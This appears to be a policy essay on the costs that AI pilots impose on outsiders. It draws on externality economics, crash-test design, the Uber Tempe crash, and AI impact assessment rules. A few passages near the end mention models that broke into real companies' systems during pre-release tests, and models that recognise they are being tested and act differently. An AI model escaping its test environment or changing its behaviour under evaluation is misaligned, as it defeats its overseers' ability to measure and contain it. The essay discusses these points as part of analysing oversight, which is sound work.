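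Faivre and Cen make a related argument about privacy and discrimination. They think pricing some rights-based harms may be wrong in principle, because it implies that a certain amount of violation is acceptable if the violator pays. In other cases, the victim's loss is so much larger than any feasible payment that a price would trivialise it.

Economists have a strong case for weighing harm against benefit when the harm is a small risk of an accident. Every hospital, road and software update carries some risk to people who did not choose it, and a rule against trading any risk for any benefit would forbid them all. Money spent on removing one tiny risk also cannot be spent on reducing larger ones.

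The answer is much less convincing when an organisation knowingly does something to people that it has no right to do. Suppose an AI system reads customers' private messages so that engineers can fix faults faster, and the customers never find out. They lose no time or money, so the account might show almost no loss, but they have still been wronged. An economist could add a price for the intrusion, but the verdict would then depend on how many engineers benefited, which seems irrelevant to whether the company may read the messages.

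An organisation can first rule out pilots that violate rights or exceed a set limit on harm, then compare the costs and benefits of those that remain. Official practice already works partly this way. The Treasury tells analysts to check whether a proposal is likely to breach legal limits on pollutants and to include measures to prevent a breach.

### Who should pay

Recording the harm does not by itself give the organisation a reason to reduce it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou explained that a business looks at its private net product, meaning what it gets back from an investment, and ignores the effects on others. He was interested in cases where someone provides a paid service and incidentally harms other people who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, and according to Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*, he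 described a "heavy uncharged loss" to the community from damaged buildings and vegetables.

The remedy named after him, a Pigouvian tax, is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Suppose the company could halve the chance of a breach by spending £300,000 on better monitoring. This would spare outsiders £400,000 in expected losses, but a company that looked only at its own profit would not buy it. If the company had to pay a tax equal to the expected harm, the monitoring would cut its tax bill by £400,000, which is more than the monitoring would cost.

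In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that economists who proposed a tax had misunderstood the problem. Protecting the victim harms the person who has to stop, so the question is which harm to avoid. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he has to pay the farmer $3 to keep that steer. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. He has the same reason to keep or sell the steer in both cases, although the law determines who ends up richer.

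Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm more cheaply. Suppose the farmer makes $2 a year from a field, and the rancher has to pay $3 for the crops his cattle destroy there. Both are better off if the rancher pays the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty. A rule that made the rancher pay for damaged crops but left no room for such a deal would keep the field planted.

All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When that costs more than a deal is worth, no deal happens, and it matters a lot whom the law protects. In David Friedman's summary of Coase's view in *The Swedes Get It Right*, the real problem is transaction costs, since an external cost usually results from decisions on both sides.

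For AI pilots, Coase's argument works best where the people affected are few and easy to find. The company could pay the maintainers £75,000 for their reviewing, or have its own engineers check the code first if that took less time. The maintainers could also refuse AI-written changes. The argument is much weaker for leaving the two million people to bargain for themselves, because each has only 40p at stake and most have never heard of the pilot. They depend on the law to make the company liable, regulate it or tax it.

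### Taxing AI

Faivre and Cen consider what a tax on AI could achieve. They give three purposes: discouraging harmful activity, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. A tax that is meant to discourage harm should ideally match the harm done by each extra unit of activity, so the government faces the same gaps in knowledge as the company with 500 engineers. They find measurement problems with every externality they examine, including these:

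| Harm | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Electricity and water use | AI shares data centres with other computing, and the harm depends on local supplies |
| Discrimination | It is hard to observe one person's loss or link it to a particular system |
| Loss of privacy | Victims are hard to identify, and the harm may stay hidden |
| Cyberattacks | Nobody knows in advance which capabilities attackers will use |

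Governments would therefore probably tax something they can measure, such as electricity or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Faivre and Cen warn that such proxies can misprice harm, because a gallon of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. A token tax could also misprice the harm from AI-written code, because a company would pay the same tax on a thousand tokens whether its engineers tested the code or sent it straight to a volunteer. The tax would discourage use of the assistant without rewarding care.

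Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens bought from an AI provider would also miss much of the work developers do on their own models. This gap is serious for internal pilots because the tests in which models entered outside companies' systems took place before release. A tax on data centres' electricity would cover those tests, but a run in which a model breaks into a real company's systems may use no more power than a harmless one.

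Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety, fairness or privacy tests. This would link the tax more closely to harm, but firms might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. They might also move their computing elsewhere, or treat any tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on.

Taxes fit the costs of data centres better, because utilities already meter electricity and water. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's regulator has dealt with unused capacity without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted power for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

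For internal pilots, a tax may be most useful for funding oversight. Faivre and Cen suggest spending some of the revenue on incident reporting systems, evaluation tools and audits. Companies could use shared incident records to estimate the chance of a breach, which none of them could learn from its own three-month trial.

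## How product safety testing protects people who did not buy the product

An organisation with no records of past incidents can sometimes test for harm to outsiders before anyone gets hurt. Car safety programmes do this for pedestrians, who do not choose the cars that might hit them. Medical device makers, courts and research ethics boards have also had to decide how far to protect people who never bought the product or joined the study.

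### How a device stands in for a pedestrian

New car assessment programmes crash cars and publish the results so that buyers can compare models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) started the American programme in 1978, and for decades it mostly rated how well cars protected the people inside. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) reports that between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388. Ratings are only one influence on these figures, but anyone who tracked only occupant deaths would have missed the rise in pedestrian deaths.

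Car occupants are fairly easy to represent because the seat fixes their position. The European programme, Euro NCAP, puts dummies of several sizes in the seats, and its *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026) awards up to 40 points based on the results. A pedestrian can hit many parts of a car, so laboratories launch separate devices representing the head and the leg at its front.

The American procedure copies most of the European one and simulates a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h. Testers run a tape from the ground up over the bumper and bonnet and mark a grid of points 100 mm apart. A child-sized model head strikes the points nearer the front of the car, and an adult-sized one strikes those farther back. An upper-leg device strikes the front of the car near the bonnet's edge, and a flexible leg with an artificial knee strikes the bumper. Laboratories also check the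 devices under rules such as Euro NCAP's *VRU Impactors Specification and Certification* (2025), so that their readings are comparable.

The head device records acceleration, from which testers calculate the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity, time is in seconds, and the interval can last at most 15 milliseconds. Suppose a hard part under the bonnet stops the head in 10 milliseconds at a constant 100 g. The HIC is 0.01 × 100^2.5 = 1,000. If the bonnet crumples and stops the head from the same speed in 15 milliseconds, at about 67 g, the HIC is about 544. The slower stop takes only about 2.5 cm more room, so car makers can improve the score by leaving a gap between the bonnet and the engine.

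To turn a reading into an injury risk, researchers compare readings with the injuries they find in tests on donated bodies and in reconstructed crashes. They then fit a curve, often of the form

probability of injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × reading))

where a and b come from the data. Rating programmes choose limits with such evidence in mind and award points according to where a reading falls. These are the American limits:

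| Device | Reading | Full marks | No marks | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult and child heads | HIC | 650 | 1,700 | 50% |
| Upper leg | Total force | 5,000 N | 6,000 N | 25%, with bending |
| Upper leg | Bending | 285 Nm | 350 Nm | |
| Lower leg | Shin bending | 282 Nm | 340 Nm | 25%, with the knee |
| Lower leg | Stretch of the inner knee ligament | 19 mm | 22 mm | |

A car passes with 21.6 of the 36 points. Because the programme adds the test scores together, a car with full marks for both leg tests could pass with only a fifth of the points for head protection. A head injury is much more likely to kill than a leg injury, so a minimum score for each body region would be safer.

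### Pedestrian ratings in Europe and the United States

Euro NCAP has assessed pedestrian protection since 1997. Its 2009 rating scheme, described in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, made the protection of vulnerable road users one of four areas. Euro NCAP replaced that scheme in 2026. Under its *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026), a car can earn 20 points, half for head impacts and half for the pelvis and legs. The head tests now represent cyclists as well as pedestrians.

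The United States is much further behind. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to add information about vulnerable road users, and NHTSA planned to start with model year 2026. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the start by a year after an industry group complained that the agency had not published its test procedures. The first results came out on 18 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed. Each model's page shows whether the model passed, failed, is awaiting a result, or had no result submitted by its manufacturer.

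Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told WardsAuto that NHTSA was held back because its decisions had to pass through a divided Congress. Those divisions explain little about the latest delay, since Congress had ordered the change and the agency was late with its own paperwork.

American manufacturers run the tests themselves. NHTSA then buys some of the cars, repeats the leg tests and checks ten head impact points. It also accepts simulated results from manufacturers who have compared their computer models with physical tests. This saves money, but it works only if the agency checks enough cars to make cheating or careless modelling risky.

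Another weakness of a pedestrian rating as an incentive is that the buyer pays for protection that benefits a stranger. NHTSA defends its pass marks by pointing to forward collision warnings, where the share of vehicles meeting its criteria rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. But a collision warning also protects the buyer, so this rise is weak evidence that pass marks would lead makers to fit softer bonnets. Euro NCAP includes pedestrian protection in a car's overall rating, which gives makers a reason to improve it even if few buyers care about it.

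### Where the devices mislead

Manufacturers can design a car to do well in a pedestrian test rather than to protect pedestrians. Euro NCAP's older procedure located the corners of the bumper using a plane at 60 degrees to the car's centre line, and testers fired the leg device only between those corners. Some makers moulded small "touch points" into the lower bumper that moved the corners inwards. NHTSA found designs in which the tested area had shrunk to 40% of the vehicle's width, and it chose a different measuring tool to prevent this.

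A device can also give a false reading on a vehicle it was not built for. When the American leg device hits a bumper more than 500 mm above the ground, it tends to deflect downwards without bending much, because it has no upper body to hold it in place. A tall truck could then score well because the device does not behave like a person. NHTSA proposed giving such bumpers no points for the lower leg. Honda objected that makers would give up on protecting pedestrians from these vehicles, since under the proposed weights they would need 96% of the remaining points to pass. The final weights lower this to 80%. Many manufacturers preferred the newer leg device that Euro NCAP now uses, which behaves more like a human leg.

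Despite these flaws, the scores seem to predict injuries. An early European analysis found no effect, but it included few cars with useful pedestrian scores. In later Swedish records of about 500 injured pedestrians, those hit by medium-scoring cars had a 17% to 38% lower risk of lasting impairment than those hit by low-scoring cars, depending on the severity of impairment counted. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014) extended the comparison to about 1,200 pedestrians and 2,000 cyclists in Sweden, and again found less severe injuries among those hit by cars that scored well. German police records show a similar correlation.

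Average Australian scores rose from 7.5 to 25 points between 2001 and 2017. Drawing on several crash studies, Paine estimates that this improvement cut the risk of serious injury by 21%. None of these studies assigned cars at random, and high-scoring cars tend to be newer and may brake better, so the devices may have reduced the risk by less than the correlation suggests. Researchers could check this because police and hospitals record who was hurt and by which car. Organisations that run AI pilots rarely have comparable records.

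### Harm to anyone from a medical device

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, protects non-users through its definition of harm. The 2019 edition defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment. This definition is not limited to patients, and the introduction also mentions risks to users and other persons. The standard therefore covers harm to a hospital visitor whose pacemaker malfunctions near a new scanner.

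A manufacturer that follows the standard identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces risks it finds unacceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. This process can cover harms for which nobody has built a test device, but only if someone thinks of the visitor. The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it cannot reduce a risk further, it may weigh the risk against the device's benefits, so a gain to patients can justify a risk to a visitor who does not benefit from the scanner.

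An organisation could use the definition for an AI pilot, but would need to extend it. The 2019 edition changed "physical injury" to "injury", so the definition can cover psychological harm. But a maintainer's lost weekend or a claimant's late payment does not clearly count as damage to health or property.

### Liability to bystanders

Court cases brought after an injury can give manufacturers a reason to care about bystanders. In 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon in California when a witness saw sparks under it. The car swerved across the road and hit one driven by Anna Waters. Both women sued, and an engineer testified that the drive shaft, which carries power to the wheels, had probably come loose because of a defect. Elmore's household had bought the Rambler, but Waters had no connection with its maker or dealer.

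California already held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person did not have to prove negligence. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court ruled that this protected Waters, and that she could sue the dealer too. The court reasoned that buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker, while "the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities", so if the law distinguished between them at all, it should give bystanders more protection. The court reversed a ruling that had ended the case before the jury could consider the evidence, but it did not decide that the Rambler was defective.

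The argument fits AI pilots well, because a patient or claimant usually has even less chance to inspect the system than a driver has to inspect an oncoming car. The legal rule is harder to apply, because it covers people injured by a defective product on the market, whereas an internal pilot may involve software that nobody has sold and a loss of time or money rather than an injury. Waters also had physical evidence, including a gouge in the road about 300 feet from the collision. When an AI system causes harm, the equivalent evidence is often in the organisation's own logs.

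### Should ethics boards weigh risks to bystanders?

Research ethics boards review studies before they start, so they have a chance to prevent harm. Their rules mostly concern research subjects. The US Common Rule, which governs research that many federal agencies conduct or fund, requires boards to find that risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. A subject is roughly a living person whom researchers study through interaction, intervention or identifiable private information. The rule has no such requirement for risks to people outside the study.

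The gap mattered in 2017, when a panel considered whether American researchers could ethically infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. Volunteers could consent to a usually mild illness, but they might pass the virus to a sexual partner. Infection during pregnancy can cause severe brain damage in the fetus. The panel thought such a trial could be acceptable under certain conditions but was premature then, partly because of the risk to third parties.

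Supporters of a wider role for boards point out that bystanders have not consented and may not know the study exists. The board already has the study plan and is often the only one in a position to ask for precautions, such as keeping volunteers in a clinic until they are no longer infectious.

Research review boards have little guidance on how much risk to a bystander is too much. Nearly every study affects someone outside it, and a board with an open-ended duty to society could block research because its members disliked the likely conclusions. The Common Rule guards against this by excluding the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, from the risks that boards should consider.

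The two positions are easier to reconcile if boards consider harm from running the study but not from later uses of its findings. In an AI pilot, a board would then consider a wrong letter sent to a jobseeker, but not the possibility that a successful tool will replace caseworkers. The organisation would still have to consider job losses before a rollout. Another approach is to widen the definition of a participant. The Ottawa Statement of 2012, which gives guidance for trials that randomise whole groups such as hospitals or villages, counts people as participants if researchers deliberately manipulate their environment. That might cover a patient on a ward that trials an AI system, but not a stranger whom the trial harms by accident.

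Companies can usually test their own products without asking an ethics board at all.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Herzberg had no part in the trial. The user was an Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

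The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
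| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking after false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

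A fairly simple test would probably have exposed these problems. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators met real jaywalkers on the road. Uber knew about the hazard and had dummies it could have used to test the software, but it relied on the operator to deal with what the software could not.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. When testers in the UK repeated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down substantially.

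Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, for a total of at most 560,000 miles. By the rule of thumb for rare events, driving that far without a death shows only, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below about one per 187,000 miles. The rate on American roads is about one death per 90 million miles. Uber's record before the crash was therefore consistent with a system hundreds of times more dangerous than ordinary driving.

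The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. But they also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It recorded the operators on camera but seldom checked the recordings. The operator who crashed had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

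The NTSB listed two other contributing factors. Arizona did too little to oversee testing, and Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Her crossing may matter in dividing the blame, but it does not excuse a test that made no allowance for people who break traffic rules. The third parties in a pilot program include people who are drunk, confused or careless.

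Companies arguably must test automated cars among real people eventually, and the technology may save many pedestrians, but that doesn't justify testing at 45 mph with one unsupervised operator. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph, at which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. It also put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and left the Volvo's braking on. All these precautions would have reduced the risk to people like Herzberg, and none required knowing who they were. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a safety plan for expert review before it lets them test.

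### When a scripted test can stand in for a person

A head device can represent a stranger because the injury depends on physics that researchers understand and that does not change from year to year. For a similar test to work on an AI system, several conditions have to hold:

- Evaluators know how the harm happens.
- The stand-in responds as the affected person would, at least in the respect that matters.
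- Evidence links the test result to the amount of harm.
- The system behaves in the test as it does in use.
- The test covers the situations that people actually face.

The Tempe crash shows why the last condition matters. At 39 mph (63 km/h), the car had about two and a half times the energy it would have had at 40 km/h, the speed used in the pedestrian tests, so a good score would have been a poor guide to Herzberg's chances. Head and leg devices also measure only how badly a car injures someone it hits, not how often it hits anyone. Programmes need a separate test for that, and Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) includes track scenarios with pedestrian and cyclist targets.

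AI harms meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Harm | What a scripted test can measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe leaves out an allergy | Omissions from recorded consultations with known allergies | Whether a doctor or pharmacist notices |
| A claimant gets a wrong decision | Errors on past cases with agreed answers | Whether the claimant appeals, and what the delay costs |
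| AI-written code causes an outage | How many planted faults get past review | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Maintainers receive more code to review | Minutes per submission | How many submissions arrive, and whether maintainers quit |
| A model under test enters an outside system | Whether it can escape by known routes | New routes, and behaviour that changes under test |

A test for the missing allergy would come closest to a crash test, because doctors know what penicillin can do to an allergic patient and a hospital can play the same recordings to every version of the scribe. The hospital would need to repeat the test after each software update, because an update can change what the scribe leaves out. It should also keep some recordings secret, because a developer that knew all the test cases could tune the scribe to them, much as car makers shaped their bumpers to shrink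 the tested area.

A fixed test is much less useful for measuring the burden on maintainers. An evaluator can time a maintainer reviewing ten submissions, but the harm depends on how many submissions arrive and how maintainers react, for example by closing them unread. In a crash test, this problem doesn't arise because a pedestrian's skull responds to an impact the same way however many cars are on the road. To study maintainers' reactions, evaluators need real people or a simulation that can respond.

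The analogy with product safety testing is weakest for break-ins. Evaluators do not know every route out of a test environment, and some models can recognise that they are being tested and act differently. The test can also cause the harm it is meant to detect, as it did in 2026 when models entered the systems of real companies. Before testing a capable model, a developer can still check its barriers by running harmless programs that try known escape routes. Passing that check would not show that the model is safe, so the developer would also need to monitor the test and be able to stop it quickly.

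## What AI impact assessments require

A hospital can test whether an AI scribe leaves out allergies only if somebody has already thought of that risk. An impact assessment is meant to make an organisation think of such risks in time. It is a structured written account of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Most assessments follow roughly these steps:

1. Decide whether the system is risky enough to need an assessment.
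2. Describe the system and the decisions it will influence.
3. List the people it could affect.
4. Identify possible harms and benefits, and judge how likely and how serious they are.
5. Choose precautions, such as human review or a complaints procedure.
6. Get a manager to approve the system or reject it, and in some cases notify a regulator or publish the result.
7. Update the assessment when the system or its use changes.

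The third and fourth steps overlap with externality accounting, but an assessor doesn't have to put a price on anything or add anything up. Five instruments come up most often:

- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire of more than 80 questions. Federal departments must complete it before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people.
- Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance.
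- ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard with voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. It covers how an organisation should manage AI risks in general, including how it should assess impacts.
- M-25-21 is a memorandum of April 2025 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. It requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

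No organisation has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026.

### Naming people who do not use the system

All five instruments cover people other than users, but they differ in whom they include. The EU wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, requires an assessor to list "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks to them. A natural person is a human being, so the assessor need not list a company or charity that the system harms. The risks must also concern fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, so a volunteer's lost weekend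 would be hard to include.

NIST's definition is wider, covering individuals, communities and organisations that an AI system affects directly or indirectly, whether or not they interact with it. ISO/IEC 42005 similarly recommends listing the parties a system directly affects and other interested parties. Either document would give an assessor a reason to list the maintainers who receive a company's AI-written code.

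The Canadian questionnaire focuses on a department's clients, including whether they are particularly vulnerable. It also has broader questions about effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment.

M-25-21 requires agencies to document potential impacts on the privacy, civil rights and civil liberties of the public. It also requires a cost analysis, but only of direct costs and expected savings. An agency could comply by comparing the licence fee with the staff time it expects to save, without counting the hours that applicants spend correcting mistakes.

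### Evidence or opinion

The Canadian assessment's score comes from the department's own answers, though it looks like a measurement. Answers about risk produce a raw impact score, and answers about precautions produce a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

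Suppose a system has a raw score of 55%, which puts it at level III. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to about 47%, or level II. A human must make the final decision at level III but not at level II, so a department could qualify to automate a decision fully by describing its precautions, before anyone knows whether they work. Departments must publish the results, which is a partial safeguard because outsiders can dispute the answers.

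Article 27 requires descriptions of the process, the people affected, the risks, the human oversight, and the arrangements for governance and complaints. The assessor must consider the provider's information but does not have to test anything.

Of the three mandatory instruments, M-25-21 requires the most evidence. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and monitor them for harm afterwards. A reviewer who did not work on the system, but who is employed by the agency that wants it, must comment on the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the testing and assessment requirements carry over from the Biden administration's memorandum.

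In its framework, NIST also suggests basing estimates of an impact's likelihood and size on evidence from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the development team. It tells organisations to document the risks they cannot measure. ISO/IEC 42005 likewise recommends recording foreseeable harms, including those from failures and misuse, but organisations decide how much proof they need.

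Even a well-tested system can harm people in ways its tests do not cover. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using the system. Standard benchmarks measure first-order effects. They can show how often an AI system misreads a claim, but not how many claimants give up after a refusal. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests and feedback from people outside the organisation.

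Nearly all of this is self-assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that impact assessments and NIST's framework are mainly for organisations' internal use, and they propose that outside evaluators interview everyone involved, including affected communities. They tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The trials found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but two cases cannot show whether the method reduces harm.

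### Consulting the people affected

None of the five instruments gives affected people a firm right to be heard before a system goes into use.

The binding text of Article 27 does not mention consultation. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, says that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The Canadian questionnaire includes questions about consultation with outside groups, but a department that has not consulted anyone only loses mitigation points and can still go ahead. M-25-21 requires agencies to let users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate". NIST recommends consulting affected communities as necessary, depending on the organisation's risk tolerance. ISO/IEC 42005 can also only make recommendations.

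These qualifications make some sense, because an organisation can't consult everyone about every minor tool. But they leave the decision to organisations, and Kallina and colleagues' survey suggests that organisations rarely consult non-users, even when they expect to affect them.

The postponement of Article 27 came with another change, which lets organisations cross-refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that reduces the Article 27 assessment to data protection risks. Such an assessment could miss a claimant who was wrongly refused without any breach of data protection.

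### Whether the rules cover pilots

M-25-21 explicitly exempts pilots from its minimum practices, which include the testing, the impact assessment and the right to appeal. The exemption has four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
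- The agency applies the minimum practices anyway where practicable.

The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for pilots, so a year-long trial involving 100,000 people might qualify if the chief AI officer considered it limited. Agencies must publish summaries of any waivers they grant, but the memorandum doesn't require the same for pilots. The third condition could also miss most affected third parties, because when a caseworker uses an AI system to process a claim, the caseworker interacts with it and the claimant may not know it exists.

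There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Agencies run pilots to find out what a system does, and a full assessment written beforehand would contain a lot of guesswork. If every three-month trial needed months of paperwork, agencies might run fewer trials and expand untested systems instead. Capping the number of people a pilot can affect would keep most of the exemption's benefit, as would requiring that the agency be able to reverse every decision made during the pilot.

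The memorandum could also exclude office assistants altogether, because its definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. An agency might argue that this exclusion covers an assistant built into Word, although an assistant that drafts whole letters does much more than a spelling checker. Even if the definition included such an assistant, most uses of it would fall outside the high-impact category.

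Article 27 is stricter because it applies before the first use of a high-risk system and has no exception for small trials. A public body that buys a finished product and pilots it on real claims therefore seems to need an assessment. If a developer instead tests an unfinished high-risk system on the public, a separate part of the Act requires a testing plan, and people must be able to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded.

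Canada's rules cover systems in production and exclude those in test environments. A trial on old files would be exempt, but a pilot used to decide real applications presumably counts as production. An organisation can apply the two voluntary instruments to any pilot.

| Instrument | Must assessors name non-users? | Is evidence required? | Must they consult affected people? | Does it cover an internal pilot? |
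|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Mainly clients | Mostly the department's own answers | No, but consulting earns points | Yes, if it decides real cases |
| EU Article 27 | Yes, but only human beings | Descriptions, without tests | No | Yes, for certain high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | If the organisation chooses |
| NIST framework | Recommended, including organisations | Recommended | Recommended as necessary | If the organisation chooses |
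| M-25-21 | The public, for privacy and civil rights | Yes, including tests | Feedback where appropriate | Exempt under conditions |

### One pilot under two instruments

Suppose a benefits agency gives 40 caseworkers an AI system that reads claims for housing support and recommends whether to approve them. The three-month trial covers 6,000 claims. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of claims without the system and 5% with it, so the trial leads to 60 more wrongful refusals. The errors disproportionately affect claimants with limited English. Refused claimants take their letters to an advice charity, whose volunteers spend 400 extra hours on these cases. Some landlords receive their rent late.

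Both instruments would treat this system as important, because deciding who gets public benefits is a high-risk use under the EU Act and a presumed high-impact use under M-25-21. Here is what each would probably catch:

| Harm | Article 27 | M-25-21 in full | M-25-21 with the pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 extra wrongful refusals | Names the risk but need not measure it | Tests could reveal it | Only if the agency finds testing practicable |
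| More errors for people with limited English | Names it as discrimination, if the assessor thinks of it | Could find it by testing that group separately | Only if the agency finds testing practicable |
| 400 hours of volunteers' time | Probably missed | Might come up in public feedback | Probably missed |
| Late rent | Probably missed | Probably missed | Probably missed |

An assessor could complete the Article 27 form truthfully, and 60 more people would still lose their support. The form would list claimants as the affected group, wrongful refusal as the risk, and the caseworker's check and the complaints procedure as the precautions.

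Testing could measure the harm, but the agency would need about 6,700 claims decided with the system and another 6,700 decided without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. The pilot has only 6,000 claims in total. Past claims with known correct answers are a better source, and the agency could run them through the system without affecting anyone.

An assessment under either instrument would probably miss the volunteers' 400 hours, because the charity is not a natural person and its extra work does not violate anyone's civil rights. An assessor who used NIST's wider definition would have more reason to phone the charity.

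### Systems that never leave their developer

Article 27 and M-25-21 mostly concern organisations that use AI to deal with the public. An AI company that tries out a new model on its own staff falls under different rules, if any.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that most of them could be read to cover it, because "deploy" often means more than public or commercial release. But a possible reading is much weaker than a clear duty. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined four laws and proposals more closely and found gaps in all of them:

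| Law or proposal | Treatment of internal use | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered once a developer puts a system into service for its own use | A general description of safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, with some duties only for "extensive" use | Confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
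| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Officials could request information but could block only outside release | Code, data and the model itself, on request |

Neither state law defines "extensive". The word could refer to the number of staff, the length of the trial or how much the company relies on the model's output. A company that wanted to avoid an assessment could keep calling its use a trial.

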